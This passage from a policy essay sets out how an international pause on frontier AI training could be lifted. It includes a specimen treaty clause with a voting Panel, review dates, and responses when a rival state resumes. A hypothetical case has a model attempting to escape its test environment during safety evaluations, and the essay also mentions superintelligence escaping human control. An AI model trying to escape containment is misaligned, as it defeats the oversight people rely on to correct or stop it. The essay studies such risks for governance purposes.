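| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support, at a minimum | Nobody named | The prohibition continues |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Suggestions only, including years of success in alignment | Executive council, unanimously | The restrictions continue |
| Safety case | Auditors accept the company's argument | Independent auditors or the government | The block continues |
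| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass | An agency, if it wants a longer wait | The company may use the model |

The time limits in the table are precise but have little to do with safety, and the conditions that do concern safety are vague. Finke describes the same problem in agreements that cap computing power. Regulators could often manage it in earlier suspensions because they knew what a fix would look like. The Garante, for example, could ask for an age gate and later test whether children got round it.

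A frontier pause may have no known remedy. Regulators also grounded the 737 MAX before anyone knew the cause of the crashes, but investigators had wreckage to examine and decades of experience with safe aircraft, while nobody has experience with a safe superintelligence. The US pause on virus research, which gave way to a review of individual projects, may be a closer precedent. Lifland and colleagues similarly propose a temporary pause as a stopgap until there are rules for resuming training.

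OpenAI paid for its own repairs and got its own product back, but a pause shared by several companies can leave none of them with enough incentive to fund the work alone. In a hypothetical example, five companies would each gain $10 billion if the pause ended, and the safety research needed to end it would cost $30 billion. The research would be worthwhile for the group, which would gain $50 billion, but not for a single company paying the full cost. Governments could pay for the research or make the companies share the cost. They could also approve companies one at a time, which would reward the one that does the work but tempt its rivals to rush their applications.

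A frontier pause would also apply to models that don't exist yet, so users would have no product to miss, whereas millions of people noticed when ChatGPT disappeared from Italy. Officials would feel less pressure from users and more from investors and the military. They would also have less room for error, because a regulator can suspend a faulty chatbot again but may have no second chance if a superintelligence escapes human control. Lifting a frontier pause on the basis of an undertaking, as Indonesia did when it restored Grok, would therefore be reckless.

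Earlier regulators rarely had to worry about rivals abroad, since blocking Grok in one country gave no other country an advantage. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. That would leave more time before China caught up, but probably not the many additional years that Lifland believes are necessary.

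The procedure does carry over, and it doesn't depend on knowing the remedy. The clinical hold, with its deadline for the regulator and its cautious default, is a useful model. Regulators can also test a repair before accepting it, restore access in stages and say in advance what would lead them to reimpose the suspension.

### A specimen clause

The following clause combines these parts. It assumes that the United States, China and other states have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The numbers are illustrative.

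1. Condition. A developer may train a model above the cap if the Panel finds that the developer's safety case is sound and that it can protect the model from theft by a state. Each approval covers one model and at most three times the computing power of the largest run permitted so far.
2. Verifier. The Panel has nine members. The United States, China and the other parties appoint three each, and no member may have a financial interest in a developer. Approval requires seven votes.
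3. Evidence. The Panel relies on tests that it has run or supervised and on a written attempt by independent experts to refute the safety case. A developer's own assurance is not enough.
4. Answer. Within 60 days of a complete application, the Panel publishes its decision and names every requirement the developer has not met. It may withhold details that would help an attacker.
5. Review date. Every 18 months the parties report on progress towards the condition and decide whether to change the condition or the cap.
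6. Default. If the Panel misses its deadline or the parties cannot agree, the pause continues.
7. Reimposition. If an important assumption in a safety case proves false, the Panel withdraws the approval within 24 hours. The developer needs a new approval to resume.
8. Breach. If any state exceeds the cap without approval, the parties meet within 14 days. The pause continues unless they decide otherwise.

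Because approval takes seven votes, a group can block a model if its three members vote together, but a single member cannot. Washington and Beijing would probably insist on this group veto. Each run may use at most three times the computing of the previous one, a limit that roughly matches a year of past progress in algorithms and is meant to keep each step small enough to study. The parties meet every 18 months because, at that rate of progress, a run at the cap would by then achieve what had previously taken five times as much computing.

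### If the review date comes and no remedy is known

If no developer has made a convincing safety case after 18 months, the pause continues under the clause, and the parties must publish what researchers have learned. Under the 2023 letter, companies would have resumed long before then. Continuing the pause is easy to defend after one review, but by the fourth, six years will have passed, and if the reports show no progress, the pause will be hard to distinguish from a ban.

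The clause can't produce a remedy, but it forces governments to choose publicly. They can fund more research, keep the pause and explain why, or reverse course by weakening the condition and openly accepting the risk.

A deeper problem is that the remedy may require the training that the pause forbids. Amodei expects to learn a great deal from existing models, which researchers could keep studying during a pause. But Scher and colleagues think harder alignment problems will probably appear only in more capable systems, when people might not recover from a failure. Small approved steps are a compromise. They would let researchers meet new problems gradually, provided the dangerous ones don't all appear within a single step.

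### If the company and the verifier disagree

Suppose a developer gives its model 2,000 chances to escape from a test environment, and it never tries. The developer applies to resume. The Panel's experts use a different method and record three attempts in 500 tests. The developer calls their method unrealistic.

Both sides may be honest. Two thousand tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the true failure rate is below about 0.15% (three divided by 2,000). A company running a million similar tasks a day could still face as many as 1,500 attempts daily. The Panel's three attempts might reflect a real weakness or only a strange test.

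Under the clause, the model stays paused, and the developer learns within 60 days which requirement the model failed. The developer can repair the model or show that the Panel's test could never resemble real use. A similar explanation would have made the Fable 5 dispute easier to follow, because the public never saw the government's evidence.

The Panel's members might refuse too often, since people would blame them for an accident but seldom for a delay. Members of Congress have made a similar complaint about the FDA. Westover fears instead that the Panel would give in to pressure. The seven-vote rule protects better against pressure from one country than against excessive caution. Publishing the Panel's reasons would help with both problems, because other experts could criticize a poorly reasoned refusal or approval. Keeping the developer liable for any harm would also help, because the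 developer would still have a reason to care about the model's safety after approval. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting this for AI legislation in general.

### If a rival state resumes

If satellite images and an informant reveal that a state is training a model far above the cap, how long the other parties can safely wait depends on which state it is. A country with few chips might need years to catch up, and the parties could use that time to cut off its chip supply and impose sanctions. If China or the United States resumed, the other might have only months to respond.

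The clause gives the parties 14 days to check the evidence and respond together. An advance agreement that everyone may resume if anyone does would reassure each government that it won't be left behind, but a single state, or even a false alarm, could then end the pause worldwide.

Scher and colleagues accept that no clause would keep a government in the agreement if it thought its survival was at stake. Their draft lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice, but the state would first have to give up or disable its large AI chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They would have to state publicly what would make them stop, either when they acted or as soon as security allowed. The draft is less specific about what would end the pause itself. Scher and colleagues think an explicit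 threat would deter states from racing, but a threat that failed could start a war between nuclear powers.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research now and try very hard to reach an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government tried to slow China down. This would at least preserve some caution after the pause had failed. But China would also be judging how slowly it could go without losing, and each country could mistake the other's slow restart for the start of a race.
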